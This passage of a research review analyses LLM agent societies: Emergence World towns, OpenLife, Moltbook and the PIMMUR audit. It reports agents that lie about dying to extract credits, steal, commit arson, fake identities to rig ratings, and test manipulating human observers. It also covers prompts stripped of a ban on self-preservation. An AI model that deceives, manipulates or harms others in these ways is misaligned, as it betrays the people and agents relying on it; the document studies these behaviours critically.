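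Exclusion can also work when the excluded agent learns nothing from it. Zhu and colleagues introduced a greedy agent that always refused to give, and the others increasingly stopped giving to it as word spread. This limited how much the greedy agent could take, and it worked because the agent kept its name, so the others could recognize it.

Names matter for rewarding good behavior too. In Chen's experiment, agents could still favor members of their own group when group labels were hidden, and tests with fresh aliases showed that they did so by recognizing individuals. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) applies the same principle on a larger scale with Cairn, a system that gives each agent one standard identity so that ratings from different observers can be combined. In a field study with 5,000 agents, Cairn's rating criteria distinguished between agents. Cairn also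 gives older ratings less weight, which should help when an agent's behavior changes slowly. After a sudden change of model, however, the agent would still have ratings based on the previous model's behavior.

A fixed name is worth less if its owner can easily get another. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), a study of the economics of such markets, finds that reputation alone may fail to discipline behavior when a new identity is cheap enough. Exclusion, legal liability and high costs of re-entry can partly make up for this. Hu and colleagues grant that a large enough deposit could make fake identities uneconomical, but object that economic regulation, rather than reputation, would then be controlling behavior. The distinction matters less if the deposit is what gives agents a reason to keep a good record. But a deposit doesn't help anyone detect that an operator has replaced the model behind a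 trusted name.

Open registries of agents don't yet provide these safeguards reliably. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined agents registered under ERC-8004, a standard for recording agents' identities and ratings on blockchains. Most registered identities had no working agent behind them, and fake identities were widely used to manipulate ratings on all three blockchains studied. The paper recommends tying each rating to an interaction that others can verify and making influence over ratings more expensive when more is at stake.

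## Long-running agent towns and public networks of agents

The agents in most reputation experiments lasted a few dozen rounds and faced the same kind of choice in each one. A few projects have kept agents running for days or weeks, long enough to build up a history, and given them many more things to do. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns for up to 15 days. Every town had the same ten residents, and only the underlying model differed. Four towns each ran on a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four.

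### What each resident was given

The software rebuilt a resident's prompt at every turn from these parts:

- A name, a profession, a list of personality traits and a paragraph about the role. The paragraph ends with a goal called a "north star". For Lovely, the community anchor, the goal is a community with living culture.
- The name of the model it runs on.
- Three kinds of memory: a record of events and conversations, a diary, and a list of relationships with labels and levels of trust.
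- A "soul", which holds short statements the resident has written about its core beliefs. The prompt template describes these as identity truths that override everything else.
- Four needs, scored from 0 to 100: knowledge, self-care, energy and influence. A resident dies if its energy reaches zero, and recharging costs credits. Each resident starts with three.
- More than 120 tools for actions such as voting, blogging, hugging, stealing and setting fire to buildings.
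- A constitution of five articles, which residents can amend. The fourth allows them to rename or redefine themselves but holds them responsible for what they did before.

The project page, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, also mentions backstories and a manifesto shared by all the agents.

Much of this prompt encourages a resident to write about itself. It describes the profession as a major part of the resident's identity and instructs the resident to embrace it. The resident must end every turn with two or three words about its emotional state, such as "quietly content" or "mildly annoyed". The resident's ultimate goal is partly to "evolve and find fulfillment". A resident that writes about who it is becoming is therefore following the prompt, though the prompt doesn't specify what it will say.

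According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the researchers say the models were inclined to commit crimes because they had ample time to evolve distinct personality traits. The timing counts against this as a general explanation, because the residents' prompts gave them distinct traits from the first turn, and in the Grok town one resident punched another within hours.

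### Five towns with the same ten roles

The next table shows how the towns ended. The crime counts cover punches, thefts and arson, and come from Emergence AI's article *EMERGENCE WORLD*.

| Town | Residents alive at the end | Crimes | Articles added to the constitution | Public posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 32 | 249 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 12 | 281 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 15 | 360 |
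| Grok | 0 | 183 | 0 | 18 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 | 12 |

The Claude residents passed twelve measures within the first day. Over the whole run they cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favor. The Grok residents all died within about four days. Residents of Emergence World die only if they run out of energy or the others vote to remove them, and punches can't kill them, so most of the Grok residents presumably failed to recharge. The GPT-5-mini residents hardly harmed anyone, but they neglected the actions they needed to survive and all died within a week.

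All five towns used the same role descriptions, so the roles can't explain why the towns differed, but they did influence what the residents talked about. The role description for Flora, the resource strategist, mentions taxes and an economy that should punish inaction. In the Claude town, Flora proposed an "Inaction Tax" on stagnant agents, and six others voted for it. In the Grok town, Flora confronted another resident over "stagnant pitches" and tax evasion, then stole that resident's credits five minutes later. The role description seems to have supplied the theme in both towns, while the model determined how Flora acted on it.

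Chance could also have contributed to the differences. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report that the overall outcome was consistent, but their figures come from one run per town. Alisch and colleagues could count what recurred across ten worlds. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt the town with only Grok residents and found that runs with identical rules varied widely. They also found that one agent was the dominant offender and that its prompt had instigated its offenses.

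### Residents that said they were dying

Some self-descriptions can be checked against the town's records. For example, a resident would falsely tell several others that it had no credits and would shut down unless they sent it one. Akkil and colleagues had a language model flag possible deceptions among 70,489 logged actions, then compared each flag with the credit ledger and other records. They confirmed 18 of these false claims in the Claude town, 7 in the mixed town, 4 in the Grok town and 3 in the Gemini town.

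The Claude town, which had no recorded crimes, therefore had the most confirmed lies. All 29 of its flags came from about six episodes, because a claim made to five neighbors counts five times. All its residents also survived, which gave them more time to make such claims than the Grok residents had.

Pleas for credits were addressed to other agents, so these self-descriptions depended on an audience in a way that a diary entry need not. They also depended on the scaffold, which made credits necessary for survival and let residents give them away. But they did not reliably describe a resident's condition. In the Grok town, a resident called Mira announced that its energy was at zero and it was dying while it held about 15 credits, which it never spent on recharging. If Mira was trying to survive, the lie was useless, and it may simply have been repeating a dramatic line that no longer related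 to its situation.

### What the mixed town shows about peers

In the mixed town, two residents ran on Claude, two on GPT-5-mini, three on Grok and three on Gemini. For each model, Akkil and colleagues compared how often its residents broke the rules in this town and in the town where every resident ran on that model.

| Model | Share of actions that broke the rules, mixed town | Share in the model's own town |
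| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | 4.2% | 5.3% |
| Grok | 0.4% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Claude | 0.04% | 0% |

Akkil and colleagues call this pattern "normative drift", meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of those around it. The Grok residents changed the most, breaking the rules about a tenth as often when they lived with agents running on other models. The researchers suggest that the more peaceful majority restrained them.

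The comparison is flawed because it covers different roles in each town. In the mixed town, Grok ran only the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist. The 4.6% comes from all ten roles, including Flora and Anchor, who were both prominent in the Grok town's early violence. Anchor is the conflict mediator, and its prompt recommends "physical confrontations". Comparing the same three residents in both towns would remove this problem. Some of the drop might remain, since according to the paper, Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, threw a punch on the first day in the Grok town.

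Even if the drop is real, it could come from a lack of retaliation rather than from the restraining influence of peaceful neighbors. Violence in the Grok town spread through retaliation, with one punch answered by another within the same minute. A Grok resident whose victims don't hit back will have fewer reasons to hit again, even if it hasn't picked up a norm.

Residents running on the same model also behaved differently, because of either their roles or their separate histories. Two Gemini residents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations that the paper attributes to individual residents of the mixed town. Anchor, who also ran on Gemini, committed only three, even though its prompt comes close to recommending violence. The total of 237 is lower than the company's 352, so the two counts must differ in what they include.

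The Claude residents provide the clearest case of a peer changing an agent's conduct. Kade, the risk researcher, broke no rules in 1,826 actions in the Claude town. In the mixed town, Flora repeatedly burned down buildings, including Kade's home twice. On day 10, Kade told Flora, "You burned my home twice", and then stole from Flora twice. Akkil and colleagues count the threat and the two thefts as Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions.

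The difference in rates is weak evidence. If Kade had broken rules equally often in both towns, the expected number of violations in the Claude town would be 1.3, and the chance of seeing none would be about one in four. The content of the threat is much better evidence, because Kade named Flora and the fires, and would have had no reason for revenge if no neighbor had committed arson.

Kade's three acts against one arsonist don't establish Emergence AI's further suggestion that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. An agent that had learned a norm of stealing would also steal from others, or keep stealing after the fires stopped. Lovely, the other Claude resident of the same town, broke no rules. Experimenters could test the narrower claim by burning Kade's home in the otherwise peaceful Claude town and seeing whether Kade retaliated there.

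In a blog post on day 12, Lovely also analyzed 2,110 logged actions, made four predictions with probabilities, and cited earlier papers by residents, including one by Kade. Lovely placed 47 bricks in a monument to dead residents. Akkil and colleagues describe the papers as part of a self-organized research program. The program and the monument are both emergent in the weak sense, but the prompts encouraged both. The general prompt calls scientific exploration "the richest calling in Emergence World". Lovely's role paragraph describes the community anchor as the city's memory, charged with preserving shared history and creating rituals, and the deaths gave Lovely an occasion to do this.

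### Mira's vote

The most widely repeated story from Emergence World is about Mira, the behavior analyst. According to Emergence AI, Mira cast the decisive vote for her own removal after governance and relationships in the town broke down. In her diary, she called this "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". The company describes the vote as a milestone in which an agent voluntarily took part in its own termination.

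Akkil and colleagues report Mira's role, model and offenses but not the vote, and the company's article doesn't name the town. In the published run, the Gemini town lost no residents. ThePrint places Mira and Flora in the mixed town, where both ran on Gemini and had labeled each other romantic partners. That label was one of twenty relationship types in the software, and the prompt urged every resident to hug, kiss and flirt.

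Mira's role paragraph tells her to run social experiments, set up trust tests and publish analyses that "name names". Her goal is to model agents' behavior accurately enough to engineer specific outcomes. This readily explains another episode that Emergence AI presents as unprogrammed, in which Mira tested whether posts on the town billboard could manipulate human observers. She was extending her assigned experiments to humans. But her role includes nothing about ending her own existence, so the persona prompt explains the vote much less well.

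The scaffold made such an act possible and gave it some of its meaning. The constitution requires every resident to vote and to exercise independent judgment. A proposal can permanently remove a resident, and it passes when 70% of residents support it, with the proposer counted automatically as a supporter. The prompt suggests keeping a diary of thoughts and experiences and instructs residents to store convictions about who they are. Mira's sentence has the form these features encourage.

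The abstract phrase about agency and coherence also sounds like the model that produced it. Akkil and colleagues describe the conversations in the Gemini town as philosophically dense, with elaborate shared stories that had no basis in the state of the world. A different model in the same position might have abstained, pleaded for its life or voted the same way with a plainer explanation.

The outcome required other agents' votes, because a single vote can be decisive only if many residents have already voted the same way. If this was the mixed town, the other residents had good reason to vote that way, since the paper attributes 102 violations to Mira there. Her neighbors wanted her gone, but we can't tell from that whether they changed how she saw herself. She may have accepted their verdict, followed Flora, or agreed because models tend to agree with proposals.

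The Gemini town also had a Mira with the same role and the same model, and she was alive at the end. If the vote took place in the mixed town, the role and model alone were not enough to produce it. The other possible causes are the neighbors, the events of the run and chance, which can't be separated with only one run of each town.

Neither the paper nor the company's article reports which memories, relationship notes and soul entries were in Mira's prompt when she voted. These matter more than the diary, which could be an explanation written after the decision. If an earlier soul entry said that incoherence was worse than death, the software would have shown it to her at every turn as a truth that overrides everything else. Researchers could rerun the town many times from the day before the vote, first unchanged and then with Mira's soul entries removed, Flora absent or a different model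 playing Mira. If Mira voted for her own removal in nearly every unchanged run but stopped when one of these changed, they would have found a cause. If she did so in only one unchanged run out of fifty, the famous sentence would be mostly an accident.

### OpenLife's six agents

*OpenLife* gave its agents internet access, a shared Discord chat and a budget instead of a town, and ran them for about twelve weeks. Running out of money counted as death. Two agents, sami and uro, used Claude Sonnet 4.6; liv and ne used Gemini 3.1 Pro; me used GPT-5.4; and nyx used Gemma 4 26B, run locally. A seventh agent, kei, only carried out technical changes under human supervision.

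The software was built on OpenClaw, an open-source platform that wakes an agent on a schedule, called a heartbeat, and adds text files about the agent's identity to each session. In OpenLife, the agents could rewrite these files, named SOUL and IDENTITY, so whatever an agent wrote there became part of its prompt the next time it woke. A separate process searched the agent's memories for patterns and proposed edits to the files, and another posed reflective questions.

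An early episode shows how much the waking schedule could affect a self-description. At first the software woke the agent every five minutes, even at night, and each time the agent read its diary to work out again who it was. Each waking cost a few cents, so waking up and going back to sleep used most of the daily budget. After the researchers lengthened the interval, the agent chose the name sami and rewrote its SOUL file around a greeting that began "To the next self who wakes up: good morning."

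The paper takes this as evidence that a threat to an agent's survival can reorganize how it describes itself, but not as proof of a stable identity. The new text lasted, and the software used it each time the agent woke, so it was closer to a self-conception than most lines in a chat are. The account involves no other agent. The greeting quite accurately describes sami as a program with no memory of its own that depends on notes from earlier sessions, and the schedule had just made that situation very obvious.

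### How the agents became distinguishable

To test whether the six became individuals, the researchers took the text that each agent produced without an incoming message and converted it into vectors, as Smallville's software did with memories. They then calculated a silhouette score. For each text, let a be its average distance from the same agent's other texts and b its average distance from the texts of the nearest other agent. The score is:

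s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A hypothetical text that lies 0.40 from its author's other texts and 0.50 from the nearest other agent's would score (0.50 − 0.40)/0.50 = 0.2. An average near 0 means the agents' texts overlap, and one near 1 means each agent's texts form a tight, separate cluster. The researchers calculated the average for successive six-day periods, using the same number of texts each time so that changes in how much the agents wrote couldn't produce the trend.

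The score for unprompted text rose from near zero in early April to a peak in mid-May and stayed well above its starting level through June, but the score for the Discord chat never rose. The differences between agents therefore showed up in what each agent did by itself. If contact with the others had made each agent distinctive, one might expect to see the differences in conversation as well.

The six agents ran on four different models, and Roytburg and Ippolito had found that an agent's model strongly affects its style. The models can't easily explain the rise, since nobody reports that they changed, but they may have led the agents to different interests once the agents had more freedom. The existing data would allow a simple check, because two agents ran on the same Claude model and two on the same Gemini model. If sami became as easy to tell from uro as from liv, the differences would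 not depend on the model.

The agents' activities also help explain the result. By the end, sami was writing essays, uro had composed more than a thousand pieces of music, and liv was turning artificial-life models into animations made of text characters. Texts about music and texts about essays will differ even if the agents writing them have identical temperaments. Rereading files and memories could have reinforced an agent's early preference until it became fixed, much as the solitary agents on Cloos and colleagues' island kept to the activities in their notes.

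The social roles came from the record of who mentioned and answered whom. The others addressed sami most often, liv addressed the others most often, and nyx was peripheral. These positions may reflect the setup more than any division of social labor. The first agent in the group was sami, so it had the longest history, and only nyx ran on a small local model. Starting the agents in a different order, or swapping the models of sami and nyx, would test whether the positions depended on starting order or model.

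The agents did create one kind of identity that depends on others by design. To guard against humans passing off their own prompting as the work of an independent agent, sami proposed a three-part "proof of life", which the others adopted. The hardest part to fake was a set of signatures from established agents recognizing the newcomer as a continuing peer. An isolated agent couldn't obtain this proof, even if it called itself continuous.

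### From assistant to artificial life

In late April, the researchers changed how the prompt described the agents. OpenClaw's default prompt described the agent as a personal assistant, included the line "You have no independent goals" and prohibited pursuing self-preservation. It also encouraged agents to stay silent when idle. The researchers removed these instructions and described the agent as "artificial life, living in the real world". They also edited the transcripts the agents read, replacing the labels "Assistant" and "User" with "Self" and "Other".

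The new labels could matter as much as the new description. Models tend to continue the kind of text they read, and an assistant's old replies look more like someone's diary when they are labeled "Self", so the model may keep writing in that person's voice.

After the change, spontaneous messages on Discord rose steeply. The researchers say the reframing plausibly caused much of the shift in behavior, but they can't cleanly separate its effect from emergence. Around the same time, they merged each agent's separate sessions into one, and they later gave every agent $15 a day because none could earn enough to support itself. They don't report keeping any agents on the old prompt for comparison.

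The definition of "spontaneous" may exaggerate the later part of the trend. A message counted as spontaneous if nobody else had written in the previous 15 minutes. When the daily allowance began on May 9, the agents wrote less, which left longer gaps between messages. A reply sent after twenty minutes would count as spontaneous, so the share of spontaneous messages could stay high even if the agents were still mostly answering one another. The steep rise just after the reframing is harder to explain this way, because the agents were writing more then.

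An agent that called itself artificial life before late April was departing from its prompt, but after that it may have been repeating the prompt. Agents could also have learned the idea earlier, since the researchers never hid the project's purpose and the subject sometimes came up. In June, sami made the project's first income by selling a stranger a $5 book of its essays called *Living AI*. The agent had chosen on its own to write and publish the book, but "living AI" is the project's name for what its researchers hope to create.

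### Moltbook's first days

OpenLife had six agents, and its researchers understood their software thoroughly. Moltbook, the social network from which Roytburg and Ippolito took their personas, opened in early 2026 and had thousands of agents, which their owners could set up however they liked. The agents post in communities and comment on one another's posts, and many run on OpenClaw. They often write about memory, consciousness and their humans, and these posts soon drew attention as a possible sign of an emerging machine culture.

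In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), David Holtz analyzed Moltbook's first three and a half days. Identity-related language appeared in 68.1% of unique messages. But 93.5% of comments received no reply, and 34.1% of all messages were exact copies of templates that had spread across the site. Holtz calculated the share of identity talk from unique messages, so the copies don't inflate it.

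Most of this self-talk can't have developed through conversation in the way that Cooley and Mead described, because an agent can't adjust its view of itself in response to a reply it never receives. If comments used identity language as often as messages in general did, 681 of every 1,000 comments contained it. Only 65 of every 1,000 comments received a reply, so even if all 65 concerned identity, more than nine in ten comments about identity went unanswered.

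This doesn't rule out influence. A comment is a response to a post, and an agent that writes a new post may have just read twenty others about the nature of memory. The copied templates show that text spread widely, though a copy may come from an agent imitating what it read, from a script or from an owner's instruction. Interaction could therefore have spread identity as a topic even where it produced no dialogue. The figures are evidence against the idea that agents formed a self by exchanging views, but much weaker evidence against the idea that the topic became fashionable among them.

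Agents may also have started talking about their identity without picking up the subject from one another. An agent that joins a network for AI agents, with a file about its identity in its prompt, has two good reasons to introduce itself as an AI before it reads any posts. Comparing agents' first posts with their later ones could test this. If identity talk was just as common in the first posts, exposure to other agents would not be needed to explain it.

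### Identity files and human owners

*What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) followed the platform for longer, covering about 2.8 million comments from some 47,000 agents, and examined the software that assembles what an agent reads before it writes. It concludes that the agents' output depends mainly on their identity files, their behavioral instructions and how the software arranges the model's input. Apparent learning between agents may be a short-lived effect of the text in that input. This agrees with the one-week study of thirteen Moltbook agents, in which the personality file mattered more than the model.

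Much of the identity talk would then start from text that owners had written or that came in OpenClaw's default files. Other agents' posts are also part of the model's input, so they may still affect what it says. But the finding suggests that this effect should fade once the posts drop out of the input, unless the agent saves something about them.

Owners can also directly tell an agent what to post. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) looked for signs of this in the timing of posts. An autonomous agent wakes with each heartbeat and so posts at fairly regular intervals, while human prompts make the intervals irregular. Li classified more of the active accounts as influenced by humans than as autonomous, and could not trace any of the site's famous viral episodes to a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts produced about a third of all the comments.

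A 44-hour shutdown of the platform provided a partial check on the method. Accounts that Li had classified as human-influenced came back first, as expected if people were waiting to restart them. The method still can't identify the source of a particular sentence. An owner may start an agent at an odd hour without telling it what to write, or may write "you secretly long for freedom" into its identity file and then leave it to post on schedule for weeks. The method would classify the second agent as autonomous, although a person had supplied its self-description.

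### Whether Moltbook's agents changed

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) tested whether agents on Moltbook changed over time in response to the agents they met. The site's average content stabilized quickly, but individual agents remained varied and did not grow more alike, so the stable average does not show that a common culture had formed. Agents mostly continued as they had begun, barely adapted to those they interacted with, and did not form a lasting group of influential leaders. The study attributes the lack of stable structure and consensus to the absence of a shared social memory.

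In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the clones talked with the same few partners for 30 rounds, had a record of the discussion, and took on the vocabulary of their own circle. Moltbook's agents, by contrast, mostly wrote single comments to strangers and received no answer, so they had far less opportunity to influence one another. Their failure to adapt is therefore a finding about that kind of network and the software of early 2026. An agent that wrote every exchange into its SOUL file, as OpenLife's agents could, might respond differently.

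All the large Moltbook studies observe agents that other people configured, which makes it hard to separate the effects of an agent's history from those of its owner's changes. A researcher could compare networked and solitary agents on the platform itself by registering forty identical agents and giving half of them the real feed and the other half only their own earlier posts. If the two groups described themselves similarly after a month, the network would have had little effect on their self-descriptions.

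## Tests of whether emergent results survive better controls

A trial with forty identical agents on Moltbook would rule out differences in how owners had set them up, but the wording of the shared prompt could still produce the result. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) examined that risk across the field by auditing 576 simulations of social behavior and re-running five published experiments under stricter conditions. PIMMUR stands for the six principles it used: Profile, Interaction, Memory, Minimal-Control, Unawareness and Realism.

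### How the audit chose and judged studies

The researchers drafted the principles after a pilot review of 39 papers, then registered a plan for a much larger review. They searched four databases for papers from December 2022 to May 2026 and had 2,575 records after removing duplicates. To qualify, a paper had to use language models as interacting agents, study social behavior rather than skill at tasks such as coding, state what it was simulating, and describe its method well enough to assess. Three language models voted on whether to include each record. Two people checked a random 100 of these decisions and agreed with 97. The screening left 350 papers, which contained the 576 simulations.

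| Principle | What it requires | Example of a breach | Studies in breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality, values or role | Agents differ only in their names and number of friends | 14.6% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to what other agents actually say or do | The prompt states that ten others chose A, but there are no others | 7.4% |
| Memory | Agents keep and update information over time | Each agent rewords one message and never acts again | 16.5% |
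| Minimal-Control | The prompt contains only what the simulation needs to run | A study of biased belief tells agents to be biased | 53.3% |
| Unawareness | Agents can't tell what the study is testing | The prompt sets out a famous game that models recognize | 62.3% |
| Realism | Researchers check claims about human behavior against data on people | They compare the agents only with a mathematical model | 63.9% |

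Of the 576 simulations, 91.1% breached at least one principle and 14 met all six. The percentages in the table leave out simulations whose papers didn't report enough to judge. The researchers suspect that missing details often hide breaches, so they treat these rates as minimums.

That doesn't make 91% of the results wrong. The researchers wrote the principles for studies that claim to tell us something about human society, and they say these don't apply to studies that only ask how a group of machines behaves. Whether agents form roles or self-descriptions is a question about machines, so a study of it doesn't need human data, and there may be a good reason to give every agent the same profile. The Minimal-Control and Unawareness principles still matter, because they concern whether a result came from the agents or from the people who wrote the prompt.

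### Guessing the purpose and steering the outcome

To test Unawareness, the researchers showed each simulation's instructions to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They then told each model to forget the instructions, work out what the experimenter wanted, say whether the simulation replicated a social experiment, and name the phenomenon. The models identified the purpose in 65.2% of cases. A simulation counted as a breach if at least three of the six models identified its purpose.

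The rate depended heavily on the kind of study. It was 95% for games in which players divide a sum of money and 25% for open-ended societies such as Smallville, though the audit included only ten such societies.

The question itself suggests that there is a social experiment to find, so a model that can name the experiment when asked may not have been responding to it as an experiment while playing. The 65.2% therefore shows how often recognition was possible, but not how often it affected behavior. The researchers also conclude that newer models recognize experiments more often, because older ones scored 50.8% in the pilot review. But the pilot covered a different and much smaller set of papers, which could explain the rise.

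For Minimal-Control, the same six models judged whether each prompt steered agents toward the result the study was designed to detect. They flagged 50.6% of prompts on average, but GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 72% and Gemini 3.7 Flash only 27%. On 33 simulations, the models' agreement with human judges ranged from 0.24 to 0.61, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The models and humans disagreed partly because the models often counted an assigned personality as steering, while the human judges considered it a normal part of a simulation. Given this disagreement, I would treat the average as roughly half rather than as a precise figure.

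### Three agents and a theory of friendship

One of the five re-run experiments tested whether agents follow balance theory, which the psychologist Fritz Heider proposed in 1946. In the version tested, a group of three is balanced if all three are friends, if two friends share an enemy, or if all three are enemies. The original study reported that language models can reach balance. The re-run went as follows, with invented names for the agents:

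1. Ann likes Ben and Cal, but Ben dislikes Cal. This group is unbalanced. If Ann turns against Ben, it becomes balanced, because Ann and Cal are then friends with a common enemy.
2. The original prompt gives Ann all three opinions as bare facts and asks whether her new opinion of Ben will be positive or negative. This is almost a textbook exercise, and some agents named Heider's theory in their reasoning.
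3. In the new version, each agent has a name and a personality, and nobody tells Ann what Ben thinks of Cal. The agents talk, and Ann has to work it out from the conversation.
4. Ann then describes her opinions in her own words, and a program rates each description as positive or negative.
5. Three agents with two opinions each can start in 2⁶ = 64 different states. The researchers ran each state ten times with Llama 3 70B, for 640 runs of each version.

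The share of balanced groups fell from 60.7% to 34.4%. The researchers attribute this mainly to the agents no longer recognizing the theory, but results from the intermediate versions suggest that other changes also contributed. Adding conversation alone made almost no difference. Adding personalities lowered the share by 14 points, and hiding the theory brought the total drop to 26 points. If each version built on the one before, as these totals suggest, personalities account for about half of the effect. The new version also replaced a forced choice with a program's rating of free text, which could change the count by itself.

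Instead of balancing, an agent that had befriended two agents who were enemies of each other would typically remark on the awkwardness and stay friends with both. Models that post-training has made agreeable might well do this. The stricter design seems to have removed the influence of the theory the models remembered from training, and made the influence of their trained agreeableness easier to see.

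### The other four reproductions

In the second experiment, thirty agents running on GPT-3.5 discussed a fake news story for 20 rounds, and the original study reported that belief spread through human-like confirmation bias. Its prompt included the instruction, "As humans often exhibit confirmation bias, you should demonstrate a similar tendency." When the researchers deleted this instruction, the share of agents that believed the story at the end fell from 56.1% to 32.8%. The effect shrank but didn't vanish, and a gap of 16.1 points between prompts with and without the instruction remained after rewording. Without the instruction, agents drew on the model's existing knowledge more often, for instance rejecting a story about hurricanes at the equator on geographical grounds.

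In the telephone game, 15 agents passed a message down a line. The original prompt told them to do so "as accurately as possible", and messages kept much of their meaning. Without those words, the meaning decayed faster, and the researchers found no significant difference from chains in which agents had to be as inaccurate as possible. The accuracy therefore depended on the instruction. The paper's introduction lists message decay among the effects that vanished or reversed, but decay became stronger when the instruction was removed.

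A fourth study reported that agents conform to other agents' answers. Its prompt listed those answers to a multiple-choice question and then asked for the agent's own. In the new version, GPT-4o mini had to infer the others' views from a discussion. Agents switched to the favored answer less often, and in some settings the effect disappeared. Overall, the odds of switching were 1.54 times as high with the original prompt, roughly the difference between switching 40% and 30% of the time.

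The last effect, in which a few agents in a growing network become very popular, held up. Each newcomer originally chose friends from a list of names and friend counts. The researchers then hid the counts and had each newcomer chat with every existing member instead, which takes about 45,000 conversations per run with 300 agents. A few agents still became very popular, and the distributions of friend counts in the two versions were statistically indistinguishable, although a network of 300 agents is too small to rule out a moderate difference.

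The paper's five results are milder than its abstract's claim that collective effects "often vanish or reverse" under the principles. One effect held, one disappeared only in some settings, and none clearly reversed. The researchers picked these experiments partly because each breached Minimal-Control or Unawareness, so the results can't show what fraction of the 576 would weaken.

Alisch and colleagues make a similar comparison outside the audit. Studies that ask agents to pick partners from a list find a strong preference for partners with similar attributes. In Alisch and colleagues' simulation, where agents wrote to whomever they liked, agents showed no preference for others from the same region and only a weak tendency to connect with similar personalities. Asking an agent to choose a friend from a list of attributes may itself suggest that the attributes should matter.

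### Acting out a known result

Training text that describes a famous experiment often goes on to give the result. When a prompt closely resembles such a description, a model that continues it the same way will reproduce the result without the social process that produced it in people.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that researchers can't tell from observation alone whether a behavior emerged from the models' interactions or came from their training data. They gave 14 models the rules of a game in which two players score points by choosing the same word. Most models' answers identified it as a coordination game and included the strategy of repeating a choice that has worked. Fewer predicted that the whole group would settle on one word. They doubt that disguising the words would help, because the structure of the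 game would still be recognizable. A new game would be better, but it's hard to invent one that is also worth studying.

The problem is worse for roles and selves, because there are far more stories about people finding their place in a community or discovering who they are than there are accounts of coordination experiments. A model can draw on these stories without recognizing a study. The low recognition rate for open-ended societies is therefore less reassuring than it looks, since these simulations often have no single hypothesis to guess. A model that can't name any theory may still give a village a blacksmith, give a ruthless trader a moment of honesty, and have an AI left alone muse about existence. The training text of newer models probably also includes accounts of Smallville.

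One way to test whether agents are following a familiar story about village life would be to simulate a village where that story is wrong. Suppose nothing grows in the fields and all the food is in a cave. If agents still settle down as farmers and describe themselves as feeding the village, they are following the story. If they give up farming after a few failed harvests and one of them becomes known as the mushroom gatherer, events in the village have at least overridden the story.

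### Objections to stricter controls

Realistic agents need some profile, because without one the model will tend to fall back on its usual assistant character, which isn't neutral. *The PIMMUR Principles* accepts that agents need profiles and holds that whether a profile is suitable depends on the research question. Making most agents selfish would spoil a general study of whether agents share, but it would be fine in a study of how selfish agents share. The same reasoning applies to self-descriptions. If John Lin's profile calls him a shopkeeper, he can't be used as evidence that occupations emerge, but he can still be used as evidence about how a shopkeeper might come to see himself as generous, provided that the profile neither says nor implies that he is.

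Human participants guess hypotheses too. The audit cites a 1959 study of hypnosis by the psychologist Martin Orne, in which the effect appeared only among participants who could state what the experimenter expected. Barrie and Törnberg note that economics students reach the textbook outcome of coordination games more often than other people do. So recognition alone is no reason to discard a whole field. But a person who guesses the hypothesis usually spoils only their own answers, while thirty agents running on the same model may all respond to the same cue. Researchers could reduce the problem by using models trained only on old texts, such as Talkie-13B, whose training data shouldn't include later experiments but would still include many novels about villages.

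In *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate*, Chen, Badshah and colleagues (2025) object to tight designs in general, arguing that researchers should embrace unpredictability in agent societies and that fixed tasks prevent new behavior from emerging. This is a fair complaint about narrow benchmarks, but an open-ended world can still have controls. In Alisch and colleagues' ten runs of a world without tasks, 32 of the 37 world-level measures were stable.

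### A convention that no single agent prefers

Some collective effects persist under tight controls. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied the game that Barrie and Törnberg later showed to their models. In the main version, 24 agents share a list of ten letters. The software repeatedly pairs two agents at random, and each picks a letter without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. An agent's prompt contains its last five rounds and its score. The prompt mentions only two players, so the agent isn't told that it belongs to a group.

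With all four models tested, every agent came to use the same letter, although nobody had rewarded agreement across the group. Three of the models did so within about 15 rounds per agent, and groups of up to 200 agents also agreed.

The more surprising result was that some letters won much more often than others, even when single agents had no measurable preference between them. The researchers traced how this happened in Llama 3.1 70B with only two letters, Q and M:

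| Interaction | Agents choosing M |
| --- | --- |
| First, with no memory | 50.8% |
| Second | 48.7% |
| Third | 56.3% |

The first two figures are statistically compatible with an even split. The bias appears in the third interaction because the model responds differently to mirror-image histories. Agents that had failed to match with M and then with Q went back to M 84.8% of the time, while those that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. Agents that favor M then make M more common in their partners' histories, and M's lead grows until every agent uses it.

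Barrie and Törnberg object that the models may be reproducing what they know about such games, and that the simulation's rule of keeping only the last matching word makes agreement likely anyway. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that the rule is a standard part of the game and favors no particular word. When they asked the models about the game, every response described two players, not a population. Repeating the first successful letter is sensible with one partner, but in a group it would leave different pairs stuck on different letters.

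They also point to experiments in which some stubborn agents always used a different letter from the rest of the group. Once there were enough of them, the others gave up their convention. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, depending on the model and the letter. A model reciting the rule to stick with a winning choice wouldn't switch.

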